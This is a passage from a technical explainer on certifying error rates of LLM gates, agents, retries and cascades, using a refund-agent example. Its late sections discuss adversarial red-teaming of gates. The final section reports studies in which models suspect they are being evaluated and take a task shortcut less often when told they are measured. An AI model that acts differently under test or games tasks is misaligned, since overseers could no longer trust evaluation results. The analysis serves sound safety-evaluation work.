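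Bourigault and colleagues therefore use Lean to help score answers, and reference answers to label them. Their gate uses the share of the model's 32 sampled solutions that have a proved answer. When that share was at least three quarters, the leading proved answer was correct 96 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when it was less than a quarter. With 151 labelled problems, a 15 percent error target and a correction for 125 threshold settings, the gate was never certified in 20 random splits using the general translator. A translator specialised in theorem proving raised the share of problems with a proof to 79 percent, and the gate was certified in 17 splits. The gate then accepted about 48 percent of problems, and 98 percent of the accepted answers were correct. A 1 percent error rate could not have been certified in any of these splits, because 151 labels are too few.

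### When people mislabel

The equation for judges also applies to people. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5 percent of correct answers, a perfect gate has only a 22 percent chance of passing 299 answers without a flag. A colleague can review the few flagged answers with little effort, but should see them mixed with unflagged ones so that the colleague doesn't know which verdicts would allow the gate to be certified.

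Missed errors are more dangerous because nobody reviews an answer that the grader approved. The company can allow for them by planting known wrong answers among those it sends to the graders. If the graders catch all 17 planted errors, they catch at least 80 percent of such errors, with a failure probability of 2.5 percent. If they then flag none of 460 accepted answers, the rate at which they flag accepted answers is at most 0.8 percent, also with a failure probability of 2.5 percent. By the union bound, the true error rate is at most 0.8/0.8 = 1 percent at δ = 5 percent. This holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the ones that get through the gate.

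Several graders can also vote on each answer. If each independently catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of correct answers, a majority of three catches about 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags fewer than one correct answer in 10,000. But graders often make the same mistakes, especially when they work from the same instructions. Suppose the support desk's graders use a handbook that still contains the old refund rule. They approve the 20 answers that repeat it, so a gate with a true error rate of 1.5 percent appears to have a rate of 0.5 percent. The gate then passes the 1,941-label test about 80 percent of the time, and adding more graders with the same handbook doesn't help.

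Some tasks have no settled right answer. Feng and colleagues note that people often disagree about whether a response is safe, and that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate. For these tasks, the company can define a correct answer as one that most members of a specified panel would accept. The certificate then limits how often that panel would object, but a customer with different standards may find many more errors.

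## Guarantees for multi-step agents and pipelines

Suppose the support desk now lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks the policy, works out the amount, makes the payment and confirms it, taking 20 steps in total. The sequence of steps on one task is called a *trajectory*, or run. For now, a run counts as failed if any step is wrong.

### What twenty steps do to a 1 percent error rate

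If each step is wrong in 1 percent of runs, the union bound limits the share of failed runs to 20 percent. The share reaches 20 percent only if no two errors ever occur in the same run. If errors at different steps are independent, it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2 percent,

and if all the errors occur in the same runs, it is 1 percent.

To promise a 1 percent failure rate for whole runs through the union bound, the company has to hold each step to 0.05 percent. It also has to divide δ = 5 percent among 20 certificates, which leaves 0.25 percent for each. The zero-error formula then gives

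n ≥ ln 0.0025 / ln 0.9995 = 11,979.9,

or 11,980 error-free cases for every step and 239,600 in total. Certifying whole runs directly takes 299 runs without a failure. The exact binomial bound treats each run as a single case, so it holds however strongly the steps within a run depend on one another.

Most of this difference comes from certifying each step separately. If the company only needs to limit the total, it can test the steps together. Suppose it labels 300 cases per step, all from separate runs, and finds no errors. If the 20 step error rates added up to more than 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors would be below e^(−300 × 0.01), or 4.98 percent. The company can therefore certify the total with 6,000 labels in all. It needs 11,980 labels per step only if each step must meet its own limit, for instance because different suppliers provide the steps.

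### Which error rates add up

The union bound adds rates that share a denominator, such as all runs the agent starts. Accepted error rates at different steps usually have different denominators, because gates stop some runs before they reach later steps.

Suppose 1,000 runs pass the gate at step one, and 10 of them (1 percent) contain an error. The gate at step two refuses 500 runs, none of which has an error from step one. Of the 500 it accepts, 5 (also 1 percent) have a new error. If the errors are all in different runs, 15 of the 500 completed runs, or 3 percent, contain an error. Adding the two rates would give a limit of only 2 percent. The joint error rates, both measured over the same 1,000 runs, are 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Dividing their sum, 1.5 percent, by the fraction of runs that finish, 0.5, gives the correct 3 percent.

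One kind of conditional rate does combine safely. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that if step k fails in at most a share αₖ of the runs that had no earlier failure, the share of failed runs is at most

1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_K).

With 20 steps at 1 percent, this gives 18.2 percent again, without assuming independence.

If the company tests each step on clean inputs prepared by staff, it can get the wrong error rate. Li's condition concerns the inputs that earlier steps produce when they work correctly, and these can differ from the prepared ones. Suppose the refund step makes errors on 0.5 percent of complete order records and 4 percent of records without a delivery date. If the order-finding step returns accurate records but omits the date in one case out of five, the refund step's error rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2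 × 4 = 1.2 percent. A test on complete records would give 0.5 percent. If the company judges a run only by its final result, it also needs to know how often later steps correct a wrong input, which tests on clean inputs can't measure.

### How retries undo a certificate

A company may certify a gate with one attempt per task and then let the agent try again whenever the gate refuses its output. Suppose 90 percent of tasks are easy and the agent solves them 99 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are hard and it solves them 1 percent of the time. The gate accepts 95 percent of correct outputs and 5 percent of wrong ones. With one attempt at each of 10,000 tasks, it accepts:

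- on easy tasks, 9,000 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 8,464.5 correct outputs and 9,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 4.5 wrong ones
- on hard tasks, 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct outputs and 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 49.5 wrong ones.

The accepted error rate is 54 / 8,528 = 0.63 percent, comfortably below 1 percent.

Now let the agent retry until the gate accepts something. Every task ends with an accepted output. On an easy task, that output is wrong with probability 4.5 / 8,469 = 0.05 percent, and on a hard task with probability 49.5 / 59 = 83.9 percent. Overall, the accepted error rate is

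0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 83.9 = 8.4 percent.

The first attempt has a low error rate because the gate rejects 94 percent of the outputs on hard tasks. When all of those tasks are retried, the gate could accept a wrong output on any of them.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted output | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 92.6% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 4.1% |
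| No limit | 100% | 8.4% |

A single retry raises the error rate above the 1 percent limit. More than half of the outputs the gate accepts on a third attempt are wrong.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let a be the chance that one attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If attempts at a given task are independent, the chance of ending with a correct accepted output within N attempts is

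(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the gate accepts any output, and a/s is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. That share doesn't depend on N, so retries don't change the error rate of accepted outputs on any single task. The overall error rate rises because more of the hard tasks end with an accepted output.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this in programming tasks. They used a short set of tests as the gate and a much longer set to check which programs were actually wrong. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the tasks that remained, wrong programs were more likely to pass the gate. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was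 free.

Using more judges doesn't reliably reduce the share of wrong answers accepted. In Iyengar's data on competition mathematics, a third of 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, but on a set of difficult science questions, majority voting cut that share by a quarter.

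The company can still get a valid certificate if it certifies the whole loop, including the maximum number of attempts, and labels the outputs the loop returns. It should also decide how to handle a customer who rephrases a request the gate has refused, because the new request is another attempt at the same task.

### Cascades of models

A *cascade* also tries again after a refusal, but with a different model, usually a more expensive one. For each question, it stops at the first model whose answer passes its gate.

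Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide an error budget among the stages. Since at most one stage accepts each question, the joint error rates add up exactly:

P(accepted and wrong) = Σ P(accepted at stage k and wrong).

A cascade's error rate on accepted answers is the average of its stages' rates, not the sum, with each stage weighted by how many questions it accepts. If every stage stays below 1 percent, the cascade does too.

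The method chooses thresholds and a budget αₖ for each stage, freezes them, and runs the cascade on fresh labelled questions. Stage k passes if (mₖ + 1)/(nₖ + 1) ≤ αₖ, where mₖ is its number of accepted errors among nₖ questions. The company uses the cascade only if every stage passes. The +1 terms are the correction from conformal risk control, so the guarantee limits the joint error rate on average over samples. The guarantee also excludes errors in fallback answers, such as the most confident answer when every stage has refused.

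Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on three public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used 255 questions to construct candidate settings and 1,000 to choose among them. They used 318, 318 and 384 questions to certify the three stages, and 300 for the final test. They report their main results at a total budget of 45 percent, where all stages passed.

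| Benchmark | Wrong answers, cascade | Wrong answers, middle model alone | Relative cost, cascade | Relative cost, middle model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 16.7% | 15.0% | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 35.0% | 30.7% | 1.11 | 1.07 |

The middle model alone made fewer errors than these cascades and cost less on all three benchmarks, so the cascades were not worth using. They made fewer errors than cascades certified as a whole, but only by four to six questions out of 300.

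The lowest error budgets that passed certification were 35 percent on MMLU, 30 percent on GSM8K and 40 percent on HellaSwag. On GSM8K with a 25 percent budget, the stages' corrected error rates added up to only 18.2 percent, but the last stage's rate was 3.12 percent, above its limit of 3.07 percent, so the whole cascade failed. If a 1 percent budget were split evenly among the stages, each stage would need at least 299 questions without an accepted error, while testing the whole cascade by the same rule would take 99.

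The MMLU certification samples and test set probably differed in difficulty or in how the researchers processed them, although the guarantee requires them to be alike. Accepted errors at the three stages add up to about 40 percent of questions in the certification samples, compared with 17 percent in the test set. That gap is about six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

### Using the overlap between errors

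The union bound is loose when the same runs tend to fail at several steps. For two steps with error rates p₁ and p₂, the exact rate is

P(run fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q,

where q is the share of runs in which both steps fail. Li gives an example with two error rates of 5 percent and a correlation of about 0.3. The union bound is 10 percent and independent errors would give 9.75 percent, but the actual rate is 8.3 percent.

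With three or more steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair can remove too much. If three steps all fail in the same 1 percent of runs, this gives 3 − 3 = 0 percent. A valid upper bound subtracts the overlaps of only enough pairs to connect all the steps without forming a loop. Three steps need two pairs, which gives the correct 3 − 2 = 1 percent. Even knowing every pair's overlap exactly may not determine the overall failure rate. Li constructs two three-step systems whose steps have identical error rates and pairwise overlaps, yet one system fails in 73 percent of runs and the other in 96 percent.

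Li measured only two-step systems, in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. A step fails when its set of plausible labels omits the true one. Across six models and two datasets, the failure rate averaged 7.3 percent, against a target of 10 percent for the whole run.

| Method | Average upper limit on failed runs |
|---|---|
| Union bound on the calibration targets | 10.0% |
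| Separate audits of both steps and their overlap | 9.9% |
| Direct audit of whole runs | 8.6% |

The first figure is a guarantee on average over calibration samples, while the other two hold with 95 percent confidence for the systems Li audited. The direct audit needed a lot of data. Its limit was 8.6 percent with 3,500 test runs on one dataset and 1,376 on the other, but 12.4 percent, worse than the union bound, with 397 and 109. Even with the larger audits, only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset had a limit below 10 percent.

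In nearly all the failures, the model's set of plausible labels was empty. An agent can hand such a case to a person, so these rates are a poor measure of how often it would confidently take the wrong action. Empty sets were also a clear warning sign when Li moved the traffic classifier to the other dataset. At least 96 percent of the sets were then empty, and none contained the true label, even where the model's top answer was right 78 percent of the time.

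A company that can recalibrate all the steps together doesn't need to divide its error budget among them. *PASC* (2026) scores each run by its worst-scoring step and calibrates a single threshold on those scores. In a three-step language-processing pipeline, its prediction sets contained the correct labels at all three steps 3 percentage points more often than those from a union-bound split, with sets of the same size. For the refund agent, this would mean scoring each run by its least certain step and certifying the resulting gate on whole runs.

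### Calibrating whole runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also calibrate whole runs, for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T).

The system accepts a run if S is at most a threshold. The loss is 1 if it accepts a run in which any step failed, so conformal risk control limits the joint error rate on average. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

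They also show what happens if a developer calibrates on final answers alone. The share of runs that are accepted despite a failure then splits into two parts:

P(accepted, any failure) = P(accepted, wrong answer) + P(accepted, right answer, earlier failure).

Calibration on final answers controls the error rate of those answers, but not of the intermediate steps behind them. Whether a wrong step matters when the final answer is correct depends on the task. A correct refund amount based on the wrong policy document may be harmless once, but the same mistake could produce a wrong amount for the next customer.

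Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Some experiments generate retrieval, tool and answer failures at random, and others build scripted retrieval tasks from SQuAD, a public collection of questions about short texts. The "live" benchmark runs a simple counting tool and real retrieval over those texts, but it never calls a language model.

In that benchmark, the second half of the tasks was harder than the calibration data, and the target error rate was 8 percent. On these harder tasks, calibration on final answers gave a joint error rate of 35.5 percent, and a fixed threshold on the run score gave 22.9 percent. The full method gives more weight to similar past runs and becomes stricter when there are few of them. Its joint error rate was 5.5 percent, but it refused or escalated 86.4 percent of runs. If the 5.5 percent is a share of all runs, as the paper's definition implies, about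 40 percent of the runs it accepted contained a failure.

No exact guarantee covers these harder tasks, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The paper's theorem for changed conditions adds a margin to the error limit for how much the new runs differ from the calibration runs. In a separate simulation, Opoku and Banahene estimated a typical margin of 67.5 percentage points, which makes the limit useless at an 8 percent target. They present this margin as a warning that the calibration data no longer support strong claims.

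### Choosing what to certify

For the refund agent, a certificate for whole runs is usually the better choice. It requires 299 labelled runs. If checking each step takes three minutes, labelling a 20-step run takes an hour, and labelling the sample takes 299 hours. If it is enough to check that the right customer received the right amount, labelling may take only five minutes per run, or about 25 hours in total. The runs should come from different tasks, because repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore resamples tasks instead of individual runs.

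The agent still has to be very reliable to pass. As with single answers, a failure rate of 0.1 percent gives only a 74 percent chance of passing. For 20-step runs, that rate means about one error in 20,000 steps.

A certificate for whole runs doesn't show which step needs work when the agent fails. The company can find out with little effort by checking the steps of only the failed runs. Step certificates locate the problem more precisely, as in the GSM8K cascade, where the last stage narrowly missed its limit, but they require many more labels.

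The company also needs a gate directly before the payment step, because a payment may be impossible to reverse and knowing the failure rate of completed runs doesn't stop a bad one. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) argues for limiting the chance that the agent ever triggers such an action before the task ends. A limit per attempt is too weak. If the gate lets through 5 percent of wrong payments and the agent submits one 20 times, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. A refusal at this gate should therefore end the run or send it to a person.

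The paper proposes using logs of past runs to build a filter around the agent. The filter's certificate covers every agent that follows it, so the company could replace the agent without certifying the filter again. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts to describe the agent's situation, such as whether a customer has confirmed the amount, and the method is limited by how well those facts describe it.

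ToolChain-CRC includes an alarm that can stop a run before the final answer, using the same kind of betting argument as the monitor described earlier. The theorem limits false alarms, but not the chance that a failing run continues unnoticed. The alarm relies on risk scores during the run because the audited labels arrive later.

Step certificates have an advantage when the company replaces one component. A new model for calculating refunds voids the certificate for whole runs, but the steps before it may keep theirs. Later steps need new tests because their inputs have changed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) divides an agent's safety requirements among several layers. It likewise notes that the requirements carry over to a new model, but the probabilities of meeting them must be estimated again. If several layers use the same model,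 one fault in it can make them all fail at once.

The gate also needs retesting, even if nobody has changed it. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming tasks using a fixed set of tests. Of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, 1.5 percent passed the tests. The much stronger GPT-4o made fewer mistakes, but 31 percent of its wrong programs passed.

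## Why certification stops short of very rare and deliberately caused failures

Suppose the company wants to prove that the refund agent pays the wrong person in at most one run in a million. At δ = 5 percent, the proof requires about three million labelled runs without a wrong payment. If the agent handles 2,000 refunds a week, collecting those runs takes 29 years, and checking them at five minutes each takes 250,000 hours.

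### Why no statistical method needs fewer cases

The rule of three, which asks for about 3/p clean cases to certify a failure rate p at δ = 5 percent, rests on three premises:

- The system is a black box, so the tester learns only whether each case failed.
- The cases are independent random draws from deployment traffic.
- The tester has no other knowledge of how likely failures are.

Certifying a very low failure rate with fewer cases requires replacing one of these premises, because a better formula can't reduce the number. A system that never fails always produces a clean record, so a procedure that is sure to certify it must certify any system whose n cases are all clean. But a system with a failure rate just above p also produces a clean record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The procedure wrongly certifies that system at least this often, so (1 − p)ⁿ can't exceed δ, which is the condition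 behind the rule of three.

### Aircraft, cars and harmful outputs

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

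Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. The refund agent doesn't clearly fit this exception. The company can replay old messages much faster than customers send new ones, but testers also have to check whether each output is correct, and that takes most of the time.

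Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀ this is 50 percent, so after 10,000 runs without a wrong payment, the company has an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without one. The chance of no wrong payment stays at or above 95 percent for only about the next 526 runs.

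A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If ten systems built by the same method all met a requirement, and the observer knows nothing else about the method, the chance that the next one meets it is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Faults can also stay hidden for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

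In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars. Road traffic in the United States causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A developer would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show that their rates are acceptable.

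The calculation assumes that the car, the roads and the pattern of driving never change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) accepts that this is normally false but defends the conclusion. If the miles prove little even under the best conditions, claims based on fewer miles under worse conditions are clearly too optimistic.

Kaur applies the argument to test suites designed to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. The table shows how often a model would produce no harmful outputs on a suite of a given size. The StrongREJECT figures for harm rates of 1 and 0.01 percent follow from the same formula.

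| Suite | Prompts | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

A model that produces harmful output for one prompt in 1,000 is more likely than not to pass AdvBench with a perfect result. Test prompts also need to resemble real use. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to each other as to real user queries. Without further assumptions, a perfect result on such prompts puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment.

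The lowest failure rate someone can certify depends on how much testing they can do and what else they know about the system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the test set-up and the check for correct outputs can be trusted.

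### Starting from prior evidence

*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses what the tester already believes about the failure rate, instead of assuming the tester knows nothing in advance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that assessors rarely have a complete prior distribution, but they may hold a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing.

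Suppose the company wants 95 percent confidence that wrong payments occur in at most p = 0.01 percent of runs. Before testing, it has confidence θ that the rate is below a stricter level, ε = 0.001 percent. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ at ε and the rest just above p. After n clean runs, the company's confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ].

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 0.001% | Clean runs needed |
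|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary certificate requires 29,956 runs without a failure. Strong prior evidence reduces this number considerably, but a 50% prior probability of meeting the stricter level does not reduce it at all.

The company also needs some confidence that the error rate is below a level stricter than its target. If it is only 80 percent confident that the rate is at most the target of 0.01 percent, and believes nothing more specific, the pessimistic prior puts 80 percent probability on exactly that rate and 20 percent on a rate just above it. Both rates produce clean records almost equally often, so the company's confidence stays at 80 percent however many clean runs it sees.

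For simple conventional software, an assessor can sometimes argue that the program has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving software, because such software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same is true of a language model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a more optimistic view, that high prior confidence could reduce vehicle testing to a feasible amount, as long as the tests use the same version of the software. AI developers often replace a model within months, so most of the confidence would have to come from evidence about earlier versions.

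A company can also release the system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which early stages limit the possible harm and operation without failures supports more confident predictions over time. This makes deployment safer while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't certify the system before release. Strigini, who has worked on these methods, concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after testing still depends heavily on confidence before it.

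### Sampling where failures are likely

The company may know which runs are dangerous. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves two customers with the same name, and wrong payments happen only in those runs. An overall rate of one wrong payment in 100,000 runs then corresponds to a rate of 1 percent among same-name runs. The company can certify that rate with 299 clean same-name runs instead of 299,572 clean random ones.

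This works only if wrong payments never happen in other runs. If the agent also misreads bank details in one ordinary run in 50,000, its overall rate is above the limit, but the 299 same-name runs won't reveal it. Ruling out such a failure again takes about 300,000 random runs. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it measures known kinds of failure efficiently, but an upper limit on all failures must also cover unknown kinds.

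*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare failure into a sequence of more common events. Suppose the agent selects the wrong customer in 1 percent of runs, the identity check misses 1 percent of those mistakes, and the payment gate accepts 10 percent of the mistakes the check missed. Multiplying these rates gives one wrong payment in 100,000 runs. Testers can measure each rate with a few thousand trials if they can save the agent's state after one step and restart it from there many times. The estimate leaves out any wrong payment that arises after the identity check.

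Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, note that rare-event methods like these usually report a single estimate or an interval valid only for large samples. A certificate needs an interval that is valid at the sample size actually used.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Right-or-wrong labels don't record how close each case came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) instead estimates the probability that each test query leads to a harmful output, even if the model's sampled answers were harmless. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, and the researchers used this trend to make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

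Such forecasts depend on how the trend continues beyond the data. Suppose each run of the refund agent gets a risk score, and payments go wrong when it exceeds 10. Among 10,000 runs, 100 score above 4, ten above 5 and one above 6. If the share keeps falling tenfold with each point, one run in 100 million will score above 10. But a power law fitted to the first two counts predicts 1.5 runs above 6, close to the one observed, and 78 runs in 100 million above 10. The data can't distinguish between these forecasts.

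Some failures give no warning in the score. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software often fails because of a specific, non-obvious combination of events rather than because some measurable stress becomes too great. A tail forecast can show a developer where to look for problems, but it is a certificate only if someone can justify the assumed shape of the tail.

### Proving part of the program correct

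Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, reads a program's code instead of treating the program as a black box. It uses an automatic solver to prove that all inputs in certain groups lead to a correct result, then runs the program only on random inputs from the other groups.

In one example, a safety monitor receives whole numbers, and small numbers are much more common than large ones. A solver proves that every input below 50 is safe. Only 0.57 percent of inputs are 50 or higher, so an overall failure rate of 0.01 percent corresponds to a rate of 1.75 percent in that group. With the exact binomial bound, a tester could certify this limit with 171 runs without a failure from that group, compared with 29,956 from all inputs. In Ray and Thakkar's experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

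The method assumes a finite set of inputs, a known probability for each, and a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Nobody knows the probability of every message a customer could write, and a large neural network is far more complex than the integer arithmetic that DiSE's solver handles. The company can still use such proofs for the ordinary code around the model, such as a function that blocks any refund larger than the original order.

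A proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If the description assumes that every order total is in dollars, the proof doesn't prevent a wrong refund on an order recorded in yen.

### Bounding the chance of a new kind of failure

A developer may be able to tolerate failures that it already knows how to fix or contain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the chance that the next run reveals a kind of failure not yet seen in testing.

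Good and Turing's classical method estimates the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 2,000 runs reveal 12 kinds of failure and five of these appear only once, the estimate is 5/2,000, or 0.25 percent. Li and colleagues use bets like those in the monitor described earlier to turn this estimate into an upper bound, which the developer can check after every run, stopping when it is low enough. On records of coding agents, their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound that is valid for only a single check.

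This method addresses new kinds of failure, which can be as hard to rule out as failures in general. If a hidden kind of failure occurs in just over one run in a million, testers need about three million runs to detect it with 95 percent probability. The bound also depends on how broadly the developer defines each kind. If "wrong refund" is a single kind, a refund paid to a thief doesn't count as new once testers have seen a customer receive a dollar too much.

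Fixing the known failures also means that the repaired system is no longer the one the developer tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a system less reliable by any amount, and that only a long period of running without failure gives much confidence in the repair.

### When someone chooses the input

A certificate limits an average over deployment traffic, but an attacker can choose any input. If a gate fails on 0.1 percent of requests, 1,000 independent random attempts cause at least one failure with probability

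1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts needs fewer of them to succeed. Suppose all failures come from 2 percent of requests, and those requests fail 5 percent of the time. An attacker who knows which kind they are has a 64 percent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, and can then repeat whatever worked. If 100 of the 2,000 answers accepted in a week come from repeats of a successful attack, the accepted error rate is at least 5 percent, even though the certificate was correct for the traffic the company sampled.

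The company can pay people to attack the gate before it goes live. Kaur points out that a tester who adapts each attempt to the previous one has carried out a single trial, whether it took ten messages or 1,000. A second trial requires a different tester who has no information from the first.

A failed attack is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have succeeded against a weaker system. Suppose a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. Testing about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output would provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent. If the campaign also breaks 85 percent of acceptable systems, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable system. To estimate these rates, testers have to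 try the campaign on systems whose weaknesses they already know, which Kaur finds developers almost never report doing. Even then, the evidence applies only to that campaign, and a real attacker may use another method.

### What worst-case certificates promise

A *worst-case robustness certificate* applies to one particular input, not to an average over inputs. It guarantees that no change of a specified kind and size to that input alters the system's output.

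*Randomised smoothing* provides such guarantees for image classifiers. The system classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. Suppose that answer has a probability of at least q, where q is above 50 percent, and the noise in each colour value has standard deviation σ. Then no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes in colour values.

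The exact binomial bound gives q. If a tester chooses the leading answer beforehand and then gets that answer on all 299 noisy copies, q is at least 99 percent at δ = 5 percent. Sampling is not a problem here because the tester generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly.

The resulting guarantee is narrow. With colour values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, it covers changes of size up to 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally can move each by only 0.0015 within that limit, which is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The guarantee doesn't cover rotating the image or hiding part of it, unless the resulting change is small enough. It also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

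Text is even harder to certify, because a certificate might cover replacing up to three words with synonyms from a list, but someone attempting refund fraud can rewrite the whole message, attach a false receipt or spread the request over several conversations.

### Models that suspect a test

A certificate also assumes that the model handles a case the same way in testing and in deployment. Suppose 3 percent of a model's accepted answers are wrong in normal use, but none are wrong when it detects a test. If it detects a test in 96 percent of test cases and never in deployment, its expected error rate in testing is 0.04 × 3 percent, or 0.12 percent. It then has a 70 percent chance of passing the 299-case test for a 1 percent error rate. If it detects a test in every test case, it always passes, however large the sample.

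The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did. A model that is equally suspicious in deployment may behave the same way there as it does in tests.

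Other experiments measured behaviour directly, with mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a statement that the task measured agent behaviour. With the same statement, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work was done in a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

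*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line also hinted at what the task measured. Tests can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so the company can't correct for the difference by assuming it always goes one way.

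The company can largely avoid this problem by labelling answers the model has written for real customers. The support desk's labelling plan does this, since it draws from four weeks of accepted drafts and nothing in a customer's question reveals whether someone will check the answer later. Before launch, the company can let the model draft replies to live questions while staff write the ones customers receive. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly includes deployment simulation and monitoring of real use alongside fixed tests.

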